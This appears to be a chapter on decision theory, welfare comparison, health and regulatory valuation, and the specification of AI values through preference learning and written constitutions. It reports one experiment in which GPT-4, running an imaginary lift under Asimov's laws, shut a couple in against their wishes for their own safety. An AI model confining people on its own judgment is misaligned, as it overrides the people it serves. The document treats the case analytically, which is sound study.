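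Chang has a strong objection to explaining hard choices by vagueness. If it is vague whether 450 metres is near, the architect can stipulate that "near" means within 500, and nothing remains to discuss. If she stipulates that independence has a weight of 0.4, A wins, but she can still sensibly wonder whether A would be better for the residents. A defender of the vagueness explanation could reply that a question like this remains whenever a vague word has serious consequences. If a law gives a pension to everyone who is disabled, people will still argue about who should get one after the government has defined "disabled". The reply seems fair, though that argument would be about what people deserve, which may be a hard choice of the kind Chang has in mind.

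Broome's best argument concerns decisions made one after another. Suppose the architect chooses A over B in January. In March she reconsiders, but the budget has shrunk and she can now only have a version of B with a smaller lounge, which scores 5.5 for company instead of 6. Some acceptable weightings favour A over this smaller B and others don't, so she may switch, and she does. Each choice looked reasonable, yet she has ended up with a plan worse than the original B, which she turned down.

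If A were on a par with both B and the smaller B, it would be hard to say where she went wrong. If her weights are vague instead, one of her two choices was a mistake, even if nothing settles which, because under any weighting within her limits either B is better than A or A is better than the smaller B. Every weighting that ranks the smaller B above A also ranks the original B above A, and some rank only the original above A. She therefore had less reason to choose the smaller B in March than she'd had to choose the original in January.

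On Broome's view, then, the architect would be sensible to write down an acceptable weighting that makes all her decisions right, and to become suspicious when she can't find one. This isn't an absolute rule, because Broome allows that her first choice may have been the mistake, in which case correcting it means accepting the smaller lounge.

Chang, by contrast, says in *Human in the Loop!* that if the only problem is a vague concept, people may choose arbitrarily how to make it more precise. If the options are on a par, she says, the way they compare never justifies flipping a coin, though an outside reason, such as a lack of time, might. According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), her alternative is commitment, in which a person puts herself behind one option and so gives herself a reason to favour it.

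This wouldn't prevent the architect's trouble in March because, as Broome points out, people can choose without committing to anything, and the choices they face after a commitment may be just as hard. But it does give her a reason to ask the residents. If A and B are on a par, no calculation can show which is right for them, and they are better placed to commit themselves than she is.

Chang wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them back to people in the same way. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimise several objectives can't identify such choices. A program with only one set of weights will always report a winner or an exact tie. A program that tried every acceptable weighting could at least report that A and B each win under some of them. Chang would probably call this indeterminacy rather than parity, but the architect would still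 know from the report to stop calculating and talk to the residents.

She could show them mock-ups of both plans and explain that her figures don't show which is better. If they choose A because they want to come and go as they please, she can give more weight to independence when she designs the locks and the garden gate.

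## Combining different people's interests without a common unit

Residents who try the same two mock-ups may choose differently, and the architect then has to weigh one person's wants against another's. For example, a spare room on the ground floor could become a music room (X) or a workshop (Y). The architect has worked out scores for both uses for two more residents, Ann and Ben, from each person's choices between gambles, so each has their own interval scale.

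| | Music room (X) | Workshop (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 11 |
| Total with Ben's scores tripled | 19 | 21 |

The music room wins by 13 to 11. But the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so scores of 9 and 15 describe Ben's wants just as well as 3 and 5. With 9 and 15, the workshop wins by 21 to 19, even though Ben's wants are the same.

If the architect multiplies Ben's scores by a factor k, the music room gets 10 + 3k and the workshop gets 6 + 5k. The difference is 4 − 2k, so the music room wins whenever k is below 2. The zero point of Ben's scale doesn't matter here, because adding 100 to both his scores raises both totals equally. It would matter if the charity wanted to help whoever was worse off, because it would need to know whether Ben at 5 is better off than Ann at 6.

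### Robbins's doubt

The British economist Lionel Robbins thought no observation could settle the factor for converting between two people's satisfaction. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he accepted that economists can find out what Ann prefers and what Ben prefers, but denied that they could test whether her satisfaction was greater than his. In 1938 he recalled a story about an official in India who told a high-caste Brahmin that everyone's happiness should count equally. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with him, but didn't think scientific methods could prove him wrong.

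Robbins thought it right to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction when comparing their interests, and objected only to presenting this ethical rule as a scientific finding.

An architect who agreed with him might let the residents vote, since a vote needs only rankings. Suppose the room could also be a greenhouse. Four of the twelve residents rank music first, then the workshop, then the greenhouse. Another four rank the workshop first, then the greenhouse, then music. The last four rank the greenhouse first, then music, then the workshop. Eight of the twelve therefore prefer music to the workshop, eight prefer the workshop to the greenhouse, and eight prefer the greenhouse to music.

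The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule that uses only people's rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. The philosopher Williams, who thinks people can compare their desires, points out that the problem could be avoided if strengths of desire were comparable.

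### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi argued that anyone who accepts three conditions has to add up utilities:

- Each resident's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The charity's preferences meet them too.
- If every resident is indifferent between two options, so is the charity.

Harsanyi proved that the charity must then rank options by a weighted sum of the residents' utilities. (Every weight is positive if the charity also favours any option that some residents prefer and none oppose.) To see why, suppose the charity multiplies utilities instead, and compares a compromise that gives Ann and Ben 0.5 each with a coin toss that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. The toss is worth 0.5 to each of them on average, so both are indifferent, and the charity should be too. But the product is 0.25 for the compromise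 and 0 for either result of the toss, so the charity prefers the compromise. If it adds the utilities, both options come to 1 and it is indifferent, as it should be.

Some people would rather give up one of the conditions. A charity that cares about equality might prefer the compromise because the toss leaves one resident with everything and the other with nothing. The economist Peter Diamond made a related objection in 1967. If Ann and Ben both want the only sunny room, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to Ann, even though the total is 1 either way. Both objections seem reasonable, and a charity that shares them can at least see which condition it is rejecting.

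The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying Ben's numbers by three and dividing his weight by three gives the same ranking, so choosing the weights is the same problem as choosing the units.

Harsanyi proposed comparing people's interests by imagining oneself in their positions. The architect asks herself whether she would rather be Ann, with Ann's tastes and history, in a home with a music room, or Ben, with Ben's tastes and history, in a home with a workshop. If she imagines an equal chance of being each resident, she will rank homes by the average of the residents' utilities, which gives everyone equal weight.

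Harsanyi thought such comparisons were about facts, and that people base them on what others choose, say and show. If two people are alike in everything anyone could observe, he saw no reason to suppose that one gets ten times as much out of life. This is a good reply to the Brahmin, who offered no evidence, but it is less help with Ann and Ben, who plainly differ. If the architect imagines the workshop with her own tastes, she learns only what she would enjoy. She could imagine having all of Ben's tastes instead, but she would still need a way to compare what he wants with what Ann wants. Two architects who knew both residents well might make that comparison differently.

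### A range of factors

In 1970 the Indian economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people can compare gains and losses in different people's welfare to some extent without knowing the exact factor for converting one person's welfare into another's. His example was the emperor Nero, who according to legend delighted in playing music while Rome burned. To deny that the fire reduced the Romans' total welfare, someone would have to multiply Nero's pleasure by an enormous number that hardly anyone would accept.

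Sen proposed allowing a range of factors, and ranking one option above another only if its total is higher throughout the range. He called this *partial comparability*. Suppose the architect is confident that a point on Ben's scale is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 points on Ann's. The music room scores higher at both ends, by 11.5 to 8.5 at 0.5 and by 14.5 to 13.5 at 1.5. Its lead of 4 − 2k shrinks steadily in between, so it leads throughout the range. If the range ran from 0.5 to 3, the two uses would stay unranked. The architect applied the same test to the weights of independence and safety.

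The test gets harder to pass with more people. Suppose five residents each prefer the music room by 4 points and seven each prefer the workshop by 2. If every factor is 1, the music room leads by 20 to 14. But if each person can have a different factor, then in the worst case for the music room, its supporters have a factor of 0.5 and the others have 1.5, and it loses by 10 to 21.

That case requires all twelve errors to favour the workshop. If each person's factor is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, independently of the others, the music room comes out ahead about 98 per cent of the time. The architect could reasonably choose the music room on that basis, after checking for anything that would make the errors favour the same room. For example, the musicians might all be talkative people who exaggerate.

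### Looking for a natural unit

A simple way to choose the factor is to stretch everyone's scale to the same length. If Ann and Ben each score their least favourite use at 0, Ann's scores run from 0 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 5. Doubling Ben's scores makes the ranges equal, and the music room and workshop then tie at 16. This gives both residents the same influence, which may be fair, but it doesn't show that Ben wants his favourite as much as Ann wants hers, since he may not care much about the room.

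Adding an option that neither person wants can also change the result. Suppose somebody suggests a drum studio, which Ann scores at 0 and Ben at −5. Ben's range is now 10, so his factor falls to 1 and the music room wins.

Attention is a more natural candidate. A craving draws a person's mind to its object even when she is trying to think about something else, so one might measure a desire's strength by how much attention it captures and how hard it is to ignore. Everyone's attention is limited, and a desire that takes half of Ben's displaces much else in his life. But if Ben takes in less at once than Ann does, half of his attention is a smaller amount than half of hers, and someone has to decide whether to compare the shares or the amounts.

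Attention may also be a poor guide to what matters to someone. A dripping tap can occupy Ben all afternoon while he hardly thinks about his pension. At night, Ana's craving probably takes up far more of her attention than her next clinic appointment does, so an architect who weighted interests by attention would put the tablets first.

Williams looks for the common measure in feelings. He begins with a simple theory on which any account of a person's desires is correct if it makes her choices rational. Her choices don't fix the zero or the unit of her utilities, and nothing connects the account of Ann's desires to the account of Ben's, so on this theory there is no fact about which of them wants something more. Many economists accept this conclusion, but Williams thinks the theory leaves something out.

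His main example is two men, Bob and Bob*, who have similar lives and would make the same choices. Bob hates running and most other things, while Bob* loves running and enjoys most other things. Offered a run or an evening of television, both go running, Bob because he finds it less unpleasant. If we can compare different people's desires at all, Bob* wants to run more than Bob does, but their choices don't show it. Asking what they have good reason to want doesn't help either, because their reasons seem to be the same.

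Bob and Bob* differ in how their lives feel. Williams assumes that everyone's pleasant and unpleasant feelings lie on a shared scale, and connects feelings to desires with a rule of rationality. Roughly, a person should have a good or bad feeling about something she believes only if she has an equally strong desire for or against it for its own sake. The correct account of her desires is then the one that makes her most rational, given her choices, evidence and feelings. Williams's method therefore assigns negative desires to Bob and positive ones to Bob*.

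The rule doesn't make pleasure a reason to want something. If a man enjoys other people's suffering without wanting them to suffer, his feelings and desires don't match, but Williams says he should correct the feeling rather than the desire.

The argument is ingenious, but it moves much of the difficulty from desires to feelings. Someone who doubts that Ann's and Ben's wants can be compared may also doubt that their pleasures can, and Williams assumes the shared scale without proving it. Feelings can also be out of proportion to desires. In another of his examples, Sally devotes much of her life to fighting climate change but feels more intense anger when someone cuts in front of her in a queue. Williams calls this mismatch irrational, but even if he is right, an architect who measured Sally's wants by her feelings would get them wrong.

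To add up scores, the architect also needs to know the size of Ben's unit. This problem differs from that of Bob*, whose desires are Bob's with a constant added, because a constant wouldn't change which option has the higher total. Williams's rule could settle the unit's size too, since it matches the strength of a desire to the strength of a feeling, but only as finely as the architect can compare feelings. If Ann weeps at the thought of losing the piano and Ben shrugs about the workshop, the architect has some reason to keep Ben's factor low, but none to choose 0.8 over 0.9.

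### Units by convention

If nobody can find a natural unit, an institution can adopt one. Health economists use the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY. They multiply years of life by a health score, where 0 is death and 1 is full health, and they get the score from a method such as the standard gamble or time trade-off. If an operation lets a man live ten years at 0.8 instead of 0.6, he gains 10 × 0.2 = 2 QALYs. A woman who gets two more years in full health gains the same.

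In effect, this stretches everyone's scale to the same length, but the ends are fixed, so nobody can change the result by suggesting a drum studio. People who use QALYs have agreed to count a year of full health equally for everyone, though the method doesn't show that it is equally good for everyone.

For risks of death, American agencies use the *value of a statistical life*. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a web page by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains it with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. That would prevent one death among them on average, so together they would pay 100,000 × $100 = $10 million to prevent one death. EPA stresses that this isn't what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The rate doesn't apply to large risks either, because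 each person would then pay $5 million to remove a 50% chance of dying, and few people have $5 million.

The official figures are now higher than in the example. For the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for 2026, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and real incomes have risen. EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of their analysis.

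HHS derives the value of a QALY from its value of a statistical life. A 40-year-old can expect 33.6 more QALYs. If analysts discount future ones by 3 per cent a year, these are worth 19.5 today, and $14.1 million divided by 19.5 is about $723,000. (HHS gets $726,000 from unrounded figures.) If they discount by 7 per cent, the 33.6 QALYs are worth only 11.7 today, so each one is worth more:

| Discount rate | Low value of a QALY | Central value | High value |
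|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $339,000 | $726,000 | $1,105,000 |
| 7% | $562,000 | $1,205,000 | $1,834,000 |

Sen's test also works here. A safety rule that costs $300,000 for each QALY it adds this year is worth having under all six values, and a rule that costs $2 million per QALY is worth having under none. A rule that costs $1 million per QALY passes under three values and fails under the other three, so an official who reported only one of the central figures would make the decision look easier than it is.

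### Whose dollar and whose year

A dollar matters more to some people than to others. If Ann would pay $200 to remove a small risk of death and Ben would pay only $40, the reason may be that Ann is richer. EPA deals with this by telling analysts to use the same value for a statistical life whatever the age or income of the people affected. A rule's benefits then aren't valued less when the people it protects are poor, but those people may still have to pay more for the rule than it is worth to them. At $14.1 million per statistical life, removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is valued at $141 per person. A rule that removes this risk by adding $120 to everyone's water bill therefore passes a cost-benefit test, even though Ben would pay only $40 to remove the risk.

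EPA acknowledges that when a policy passes, the people who gain could in principle compensate those who lose, but nobody has to. It says officials typically need other information about who gains and who loses. Economists took up the idea of possible compensation in the late 1930s, partly because it seemed to answer Robbins by avoiding comparisons between people. But unless somebody pays the compensation, adding up gains and losses in dollars counts each dollar equally, whoever gains or loses it.

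Age causes a different dispute. HHS also values a year of life, at $611,000 with 3 per cent discounting. On that basis, saving a resident with eight years left would be valued at about $4.3 million, less than a third of the value of a statistical life. Defenders of counting years reply that everyone is young before they are old, so the method treats people alike over a whole life. This is a good reply for a policy that lasts a lifetime, but a resident who is already eighty when the policy starts didn't benefit from it when she was young. EPA's use of a lower value for people over 65 in 2003 caused an outcry, and agencies have avoided doing so since.

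The US Consumer Product Safety Commission tried the reverse in 2024, with guidance that set the value for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult value. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 through a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The commission said that the evidence came from a handful of surveys, half of them outside the United States, and that the value would halve when a person turned 18. It also worried about appearing to inflate benefits to justify rules, and said it could give children priority without changing the figure. A sliding scale would have avoided the sudden drop at 18, so the thin evidence seems the better reason.

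The most serious objection to QALYs concerns disability. If life in a wheelchair scores 0.7, saving Ruth's life for ten years gains 7 QALYs, while saving a neighbour in full health for ten years gains 10. A health service that maximised QALYs would put Ruth second because of her disability.

One reply is that such scores often come from people who have never used a wheelchair, and that wheelchair users tend to rate their own lives higher. But a higher score also has a disadvantage for Ruth. If she rates her life at 0.95, saving it counts for nearly as much as saving her neighbour's, but a treatment for her condition can add at most 0.05 a year. Another reply is to count every additional year of life as 1, whoever lives it. Saving Ruth's life would then count for as much as saving her neighbour's, but a drug that gives a patient ten years in severe pain would also count for as much as one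 that gives him ten years in good health, and he would certainly choose the second. It seems sensible to rely on the scores when choosing between treatments for one person, and to be much more careful about using them to choose between people.

### Leaving out the benefits

In January 2026, EPA said it would no longer put a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing ozone or PM2.5, which consists of particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. It announced this in its analysis of new limits for gas-fired turbines (EPA 2026). Studies have linked PM2.5 to early death, and according to EPA, these benefits had made up most of the monetary benefits of many air-pollution rules. HHS and the Department of Transportation still publish values for preventing deaths, and both issued their latest figures in March.

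EPA said its single estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It had often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, which ignores differences in where people live and in the chemistry of the air. It also said that as air gets cleaner, the harm from the remaining pollution becomes less certain. It said it would keep reporting the amounts of pollution, and would monetise the benefits again once it trusted the models. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) said that not monetising a health effect doesn't mean ignoring it. ABC News (2026) quoted EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, saying the agency would still consider lives saved.

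A range would have dealt with the reasonable complaint about false precision. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA had published ranges and tested alternative assumptions for decades, with the support of scientific reviewers. Hubbell used to lead EPA's work on these benefits, so he is partly defending his own methods. They also say the evidence supports assuming that particles do harm in proportion to their concentration, with no safe level. If that assumption is wrong for very clean air, some of the benefits may be zero, but EPA could have shown that possibility at the low end of a range.

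Their best point is that EPA still counts costs, which are also uncertain. The turbine analysis shows how to handle that uncertainty. EPA didn't know how many large, efficient turbines companies would build under a looser limit, so it assumed two to four in each five-year period, then estimated that the rule as a whole would save $34 million to $87 million by 2032, at a 3 per cent discount rate. Those turbines would also emit more nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and particles, but EPA put no monetary value on that harm.

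Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), a critical account, reports that EPA has since extended the practice to rules on vehicles, power plants and wood products, and no longer estimates how many lives a rule would save. If that is right, EPA does not seem to be keeping Zeldin's promise.

In September 2026, EPA repealed limits on carbon emissions from power plants. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Revokes Limits on Power Plants’ Climate Pollution* (2026), EPA announced the savings to business but didn't say how much the repeal would harm public health. The previous administration had estimated that the limits would prevent 1,200 deaths in 2035 alone. At HHS's low and high values per death for that year, 1,200 deaths come to $8.8 billion and $28.6 billion. The number of deaths is also uncertain, but even a tenth as many would come to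 at least $876 million, and leaving the deaths out has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

The architect could easily do the same to Ruth by listing the ramp at $9,000 and leaving the benefit blank because nobody can put a price on access to a garden. If the ramp would serve three residents for twenty years, it costs $150 per resident per year. The architect can show the charity that figure and ask whether a year of access to the garden could be worth less than that to a resident.

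## Building AI systems on values given as comparisons and as words

Suppose the charity wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions. Ruth might ask who can level the step to the garden, and another resident might ask whether to tell her son that she is lonely. Nobody can list all the questions in advance, so the chatbot's builders have to give it a general aim, such as "answer well", which is no more exact than "serve the residents' interests".

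Developers mostly use two methods, often together. They ask people to compare answers and train the chatbot to produce the kind people choose, or they describe a good answer in ordinary language and have a model apply the description. With either method, they avoid writing down every criterion, a task Heylighen thought impossible.

### What a reward score means

Developers call the method based on comparisons *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People see a question with two answers and pick the better one. From many such choices, developers build a *reward model*, a program that scores answers. They fit it, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, so that the gap between two answers' scores matches how often people chose one over the other. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

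The difference between two answers' scores therefore predicts how often people would choose one over the other. If one answer to Ruth scores 1.1 more than another, the prediction is that people would choose it about 75 per cent of the time. The score doesn't measure how much the answer would help Ruth, and the people who compared the answers may never learn whether anybody levelled the step.

As with the residents' plans, only the gaps between scores matter, so the zero is arbitrary, and here each question can have its own zero. Suppose two answers to Ruth score 3 and 1.9, while two answers to the lonely resident score −1 and −2.1. Adding 10 to the second pair gives 9 and 7.9, which predict the same choices. The original scores therefore don't show that Ruth got the better answer, or that the answer scored −1 is bad. If both answers to a question are harmful, people still choose one of them,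 and its score may be high. Because one program scores the answers to every question, it may happen to give similar scores to answers of similar quality, but the comparisons don't ensure this. A developer who wants to know whether an answer is good enough to send has to ask people that directly, as Harper and Cooper asked pilots whether an aircraft was satisfactory.

Changing the unit of the scores can change which answers training favours, although moving the zero doesn't. Developers commonly penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and they have to weigh that penalty against the score. Suppose the chatbot used to give two answers equally often, one answer scores 1.1 higher than the other, and the best balance under the penalty is to give the higher-scoring answer 75 per cent of the time. If the developers double every score and leave the penalty alone, the best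 balance becomes 90 per cent, even though people's judgements of the answers are the same.

The scores also depend on who compared the answers, and researchers often say little about those people. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published from 2016 to 2024. Only 29 gave the number of people who rated answers, which was usually below 100. Without this number, readers can hardly judge how far the raters agreed.

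### The same wish in different words, and different wishes in the same word

A comparison shows which answer somebody chose but not why. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, looked for the reasons in a survey that had asked 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI system should always behave.

Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent of people, and no other request was made by even a quarter. But people meant different things by it. Many just wanted correct facts. Others wanted the system to present all sides and let them decide, or to rely on reputable sources and expert consensus, and some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. If Ana asks whether a herbal remedy would help her stop taking the tablets, someone who wants expert consensus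 would favour an answer that gives the medical view. Someone who wants all sides might favour an answer that also quotes the people who sell the remedy. Both are choosing for truthfulness, but a reward model fitted to their choices would treat the difference as noise.

People disagreed more openly about whether a system should seem human. Of the 229 who mentioned it, 131 wanted it, 76 didn't and 22 had mixed views. If the 207 with a clear view each chose between a warm, chatty answer and a plain one on that basis, the warm answer would win 63 per cent of the time, a lead of about 0.54 in log-odds. A chatbot trained to score as high as possible would be warm to everybody, including the 76 who didn't want a system to seem human, unless the reward model also had information about who was asking.

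Many wishes came with conditions. For example, people wanted the system never to sound human unless somebody asks it to. People cannot express such a condition by choosing between two answers. Developers could partly recover it by collecting comparisons both with and without such a request, but they would first have to know which conditions people care about.

These percentages measure what came to mind, which isn't the same as what people want. The answers averaged 40 words, and surely more than the 2 per cent who asked for privacy would mind losing it. Classifying the answers also took judgement. When a second person independently classified a tenth of them, the two sets of classifications had a *kappa* of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

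Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that current methods must be failing to identify what people want, because well-funded models still make false statements. But developers may know that people want accuracy and still be unable to provide it. The evidence about truthfulness better supports doubting that one score can represent everyone.

### An aim in ordinary language

Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, developed a method called *Constitutional AI* that relies on written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. Developers give a model requests that might lead to harmful answers. A copy of the model criticises each answer against a randomly chosen principle, the model rewrites the answer, and the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. A model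 then judges which of two answers better fits a randomly chosen principle. The developers use these judgements for further training, much as they would use people's choices.

The words therefore turn back into comparisons, and a score fitted to these comparisons also has an arbitrary zero. But the developers can now read the aim and argue about it. If Ruth's answer is bad, they can look for the sentence that led to it, which they couldn't do with a million human choices.

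*Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Anthropic replaced its 2023 guidelines partly because Claude had trouble applying them to new situations. The replacement, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and says that it plays a crucial role in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it to create training examples and to rank answers. The constitution relies more on principles and less on rigid rules than the 2023 guidelines did, but keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons.

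OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI revises it as problems emerge. According to the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update clarified how models should respond to questions based on false assumptions and added a section telling them to be clear about their capabilities and limits.

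Both companies must choose, as lawmakers do, between rigid rules, which are easy to apply but can miss cases their authors didn't foresee, and broad principles, which cover those cases but need somebody to interpret them. An experiment by He and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, control of an imaginary lift and told it to follow the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. When a couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them in the lift for their own safety. It let them out only after judging that holding them longer might do more harm than good. "Harm" can reasonably cover both infection and imprisonment, and the law doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

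### One clause, several readings

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases on a large scale. They paired values at random from a list of 3,307 and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, somebody wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's costs. Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. For over 70,000 requests, the answers differed substantially across most of the models.

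The researchers then asked three AI graders whether answers by five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. Each grader had the full text. One of them, Claude 4 Sonnet, found fault with 48 per cent of 5,000 answers, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found fault with about 36 per cent each. In these three cases, one grader passed an answer and another failed it:

| Request | Reason to pass the answer | Reason to fail it |
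|---|---|---|
| Plan a home-school science course without evolution or climate change (the model did) | The plan contained nothing false | Leaving out established theories made it inaccurate |
| Explain how a bank decides on loans (the model gave a simplified example) | The example was educational and gave away no secrets | It was financial advice without a disclaimer |
| Rewrite a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in slang and emojis (the model declined) | The model was politely protecting the user's interests | The account was the user's own, so she could have it rewritten |

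The graders agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of answers, depending on the pair, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. If Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 had each found fault at random at its usual rate, they would have agreed on about 51 per cent of answers (0.481 × 0.355 + 0.519 × 0.645). They agreed on 67.5 per cent, which is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For all three graders together, the kappa was 0.42.

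The Model Spec may be less ambiguous than this in ordinary use, because the researchers built the requests to be difficult and OpenAI has since revised the text. Some disagreement may also come from the graders' training rather than the wording, though Zhang and colleagues checked examples and attributed most of the disagreement to different interpretations. No grader was always the strictest, which gives their view some support.

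Their other results help to separate vagueness from two faults that need different repairs. One is conflict between principles. The Model Spec tells models to assume the best intentions but also restricts dangerous information, so a model may break the second principle by answering a researcher's question and the first by refusing. The developers would have to say which principle comes first, because a sharper definition of "best intentions" may not help. When the five OpenAI models disagreed most, all five failed the compliance check in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent when they disagreed least. Disagreement is therefore an easy way to find clauses that need work.

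In other cases, the text sets only a minimum. When somebody in danger asked how to make a gun from household items, every model refused, but only some suggested safer forms of protection. All the answers complied with the Model Spec, which could identify unacceptable answers in this case but couldn't rank the acceptable ones. The architect has the same problem when two plans meet every requirement.

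*Mind the Gap* (2026) makes the related point that conflicts and gaps in a specification leave much to annotators and training algorithms. In effect, these determine which sharpening of the specification is used, usually without any record of it.

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's earlier constitution and asked five openly available models whether answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit, the models disagreed in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

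These figures are high partly because a single differing answer counts as disagreement. If each of five models independently gave the usual answer 87 per cent of the time, all five would agree only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). But for the models to disagree in 85 per cent of conversations, each would have to give the usual answer only about 68 per cent of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. The rule also seems irrelevant to many conversations. For example, it is hard to say whether a recipe for lentil soup indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. He and colleagues note that Constitutional AI includes no explicit check that a rule applies.

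Two remedies from law can reduce disagreement between models over what a rule requires. One is to tell every model how to read the rules, for example by sticking closely to the wording or by following the rule's evident purpose. In tests on the five most disputed rules, giving all the models the same instruction usually reduced disagreement, by an amount that varied with the rule. The other is to have a model rewrite a rule repeatedly until different methods of reading it lead to the same judgement, much as a government agency turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. This also made judgements more consistent.

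Consistency matters because nobody can rely on a rule whose meaning changes from one answer to the next, but a rule can be consistent without being valid. Five models would agree almost perfectly about the rule "use fewer than a hundred words". If that rule replaced "be considerate", the residents would get short answers that might still be unkind. He and colleagues allow for a penalty on rewriting a rule too much. Somebody also has to compare the new rule with the purpose of the old one, as engineers compared stick forces with what pilots said.

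### Whether a model infers the value or the style

A model that infers a person's values from examples might not need a rule, but the examples may fit more than one account of what she wants. Suppose Ruth chooses between two flats five times, and each time she picks one with a ramp and a blue door over one with steps and a red door. Her choices don't show whether she would prefer a flat with a ramp and a red door or one with steps and a blue door, though anyone who knows her would guess the ramp.

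Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built a test on this principle. They combined values, such as justice or avoiding harm, with styles of AI system, such as formal or first-name address. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices in which the user always prefers, for example, a formal system that avoids harm to an informal one that is just. It then predicts whether the user would choose a formal system that is just or an informal one that avoids harm. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the style, so guessing gives 0.5.

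The researchers had people check the materials. In one study, participants who knew the user's value picked the option that matched it in 91 per cent of trials. In another, participants matched options to descriptions of the value and the style with 98 per cent accuracy.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, released in 2024 and 2025, scored 0.30 on average over about 105,000 predictions, and all nine scored below chance. They followed the style about 70 per cent of the time, which random guessing wouldn't produce, so they must have detected a pattern in the choices. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and 40 examples helped no more than five did. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average to 0.25, perhaps because the reasoning often mentioned the style. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised it only to 0.33. When the researchers named a value, the models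 could usually identify which option matched it, so the difficulty seems to be working out which value explains the choices.

Ashkinaze and colleagues admit that a perfect match between value and style is artificial, and that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. This limitation is serious because some people do choose by style, and the examples can't show whether this user is one of them. The people in the checks had an easier task than the models because they already knew the value or had a description of it, so their scores don't measure how often people would infer the value from the choices alone. Much stronger models have come out since and may do better.

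The result still matters for reward models, because human comparisons can contain the same coincidence. If considerate answers in the training data also tend to be long, people's choices will fit a preference for either consideration or length. Developers can copy the benchmark's method and include some pairs in which the considerate answer is shorter.

### Directions in a model's activations

Developers can also look for a value inside the model. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. These lists are vectors, so developers can add them or measure the angles between them without the doubtful assumptions needed to draw a resident's wants as arrows.

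Researchers can find a direction for a trait by running a model on texts that show the trait and texts that don't, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting one average from the other. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite evidence that language models have learned linear representations of ideology, meaning roughly that a text's political position corresponds to how far its activations lie along some direction.

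Suppose each activation has only two numbers instead of thousands. Activations for letters from people who want company average (5, 2), and those for letters from people who want to be left alone average (1, −1). The difference is (4, 3), an arrow of length 5. Researchers measure how far a new letter lies along this arrow by multiplying its two numbers by 4/5 and 3/5 and adding the results. A letter at (3, 1) scores 3, and a letter at (6, 2) scores 6.

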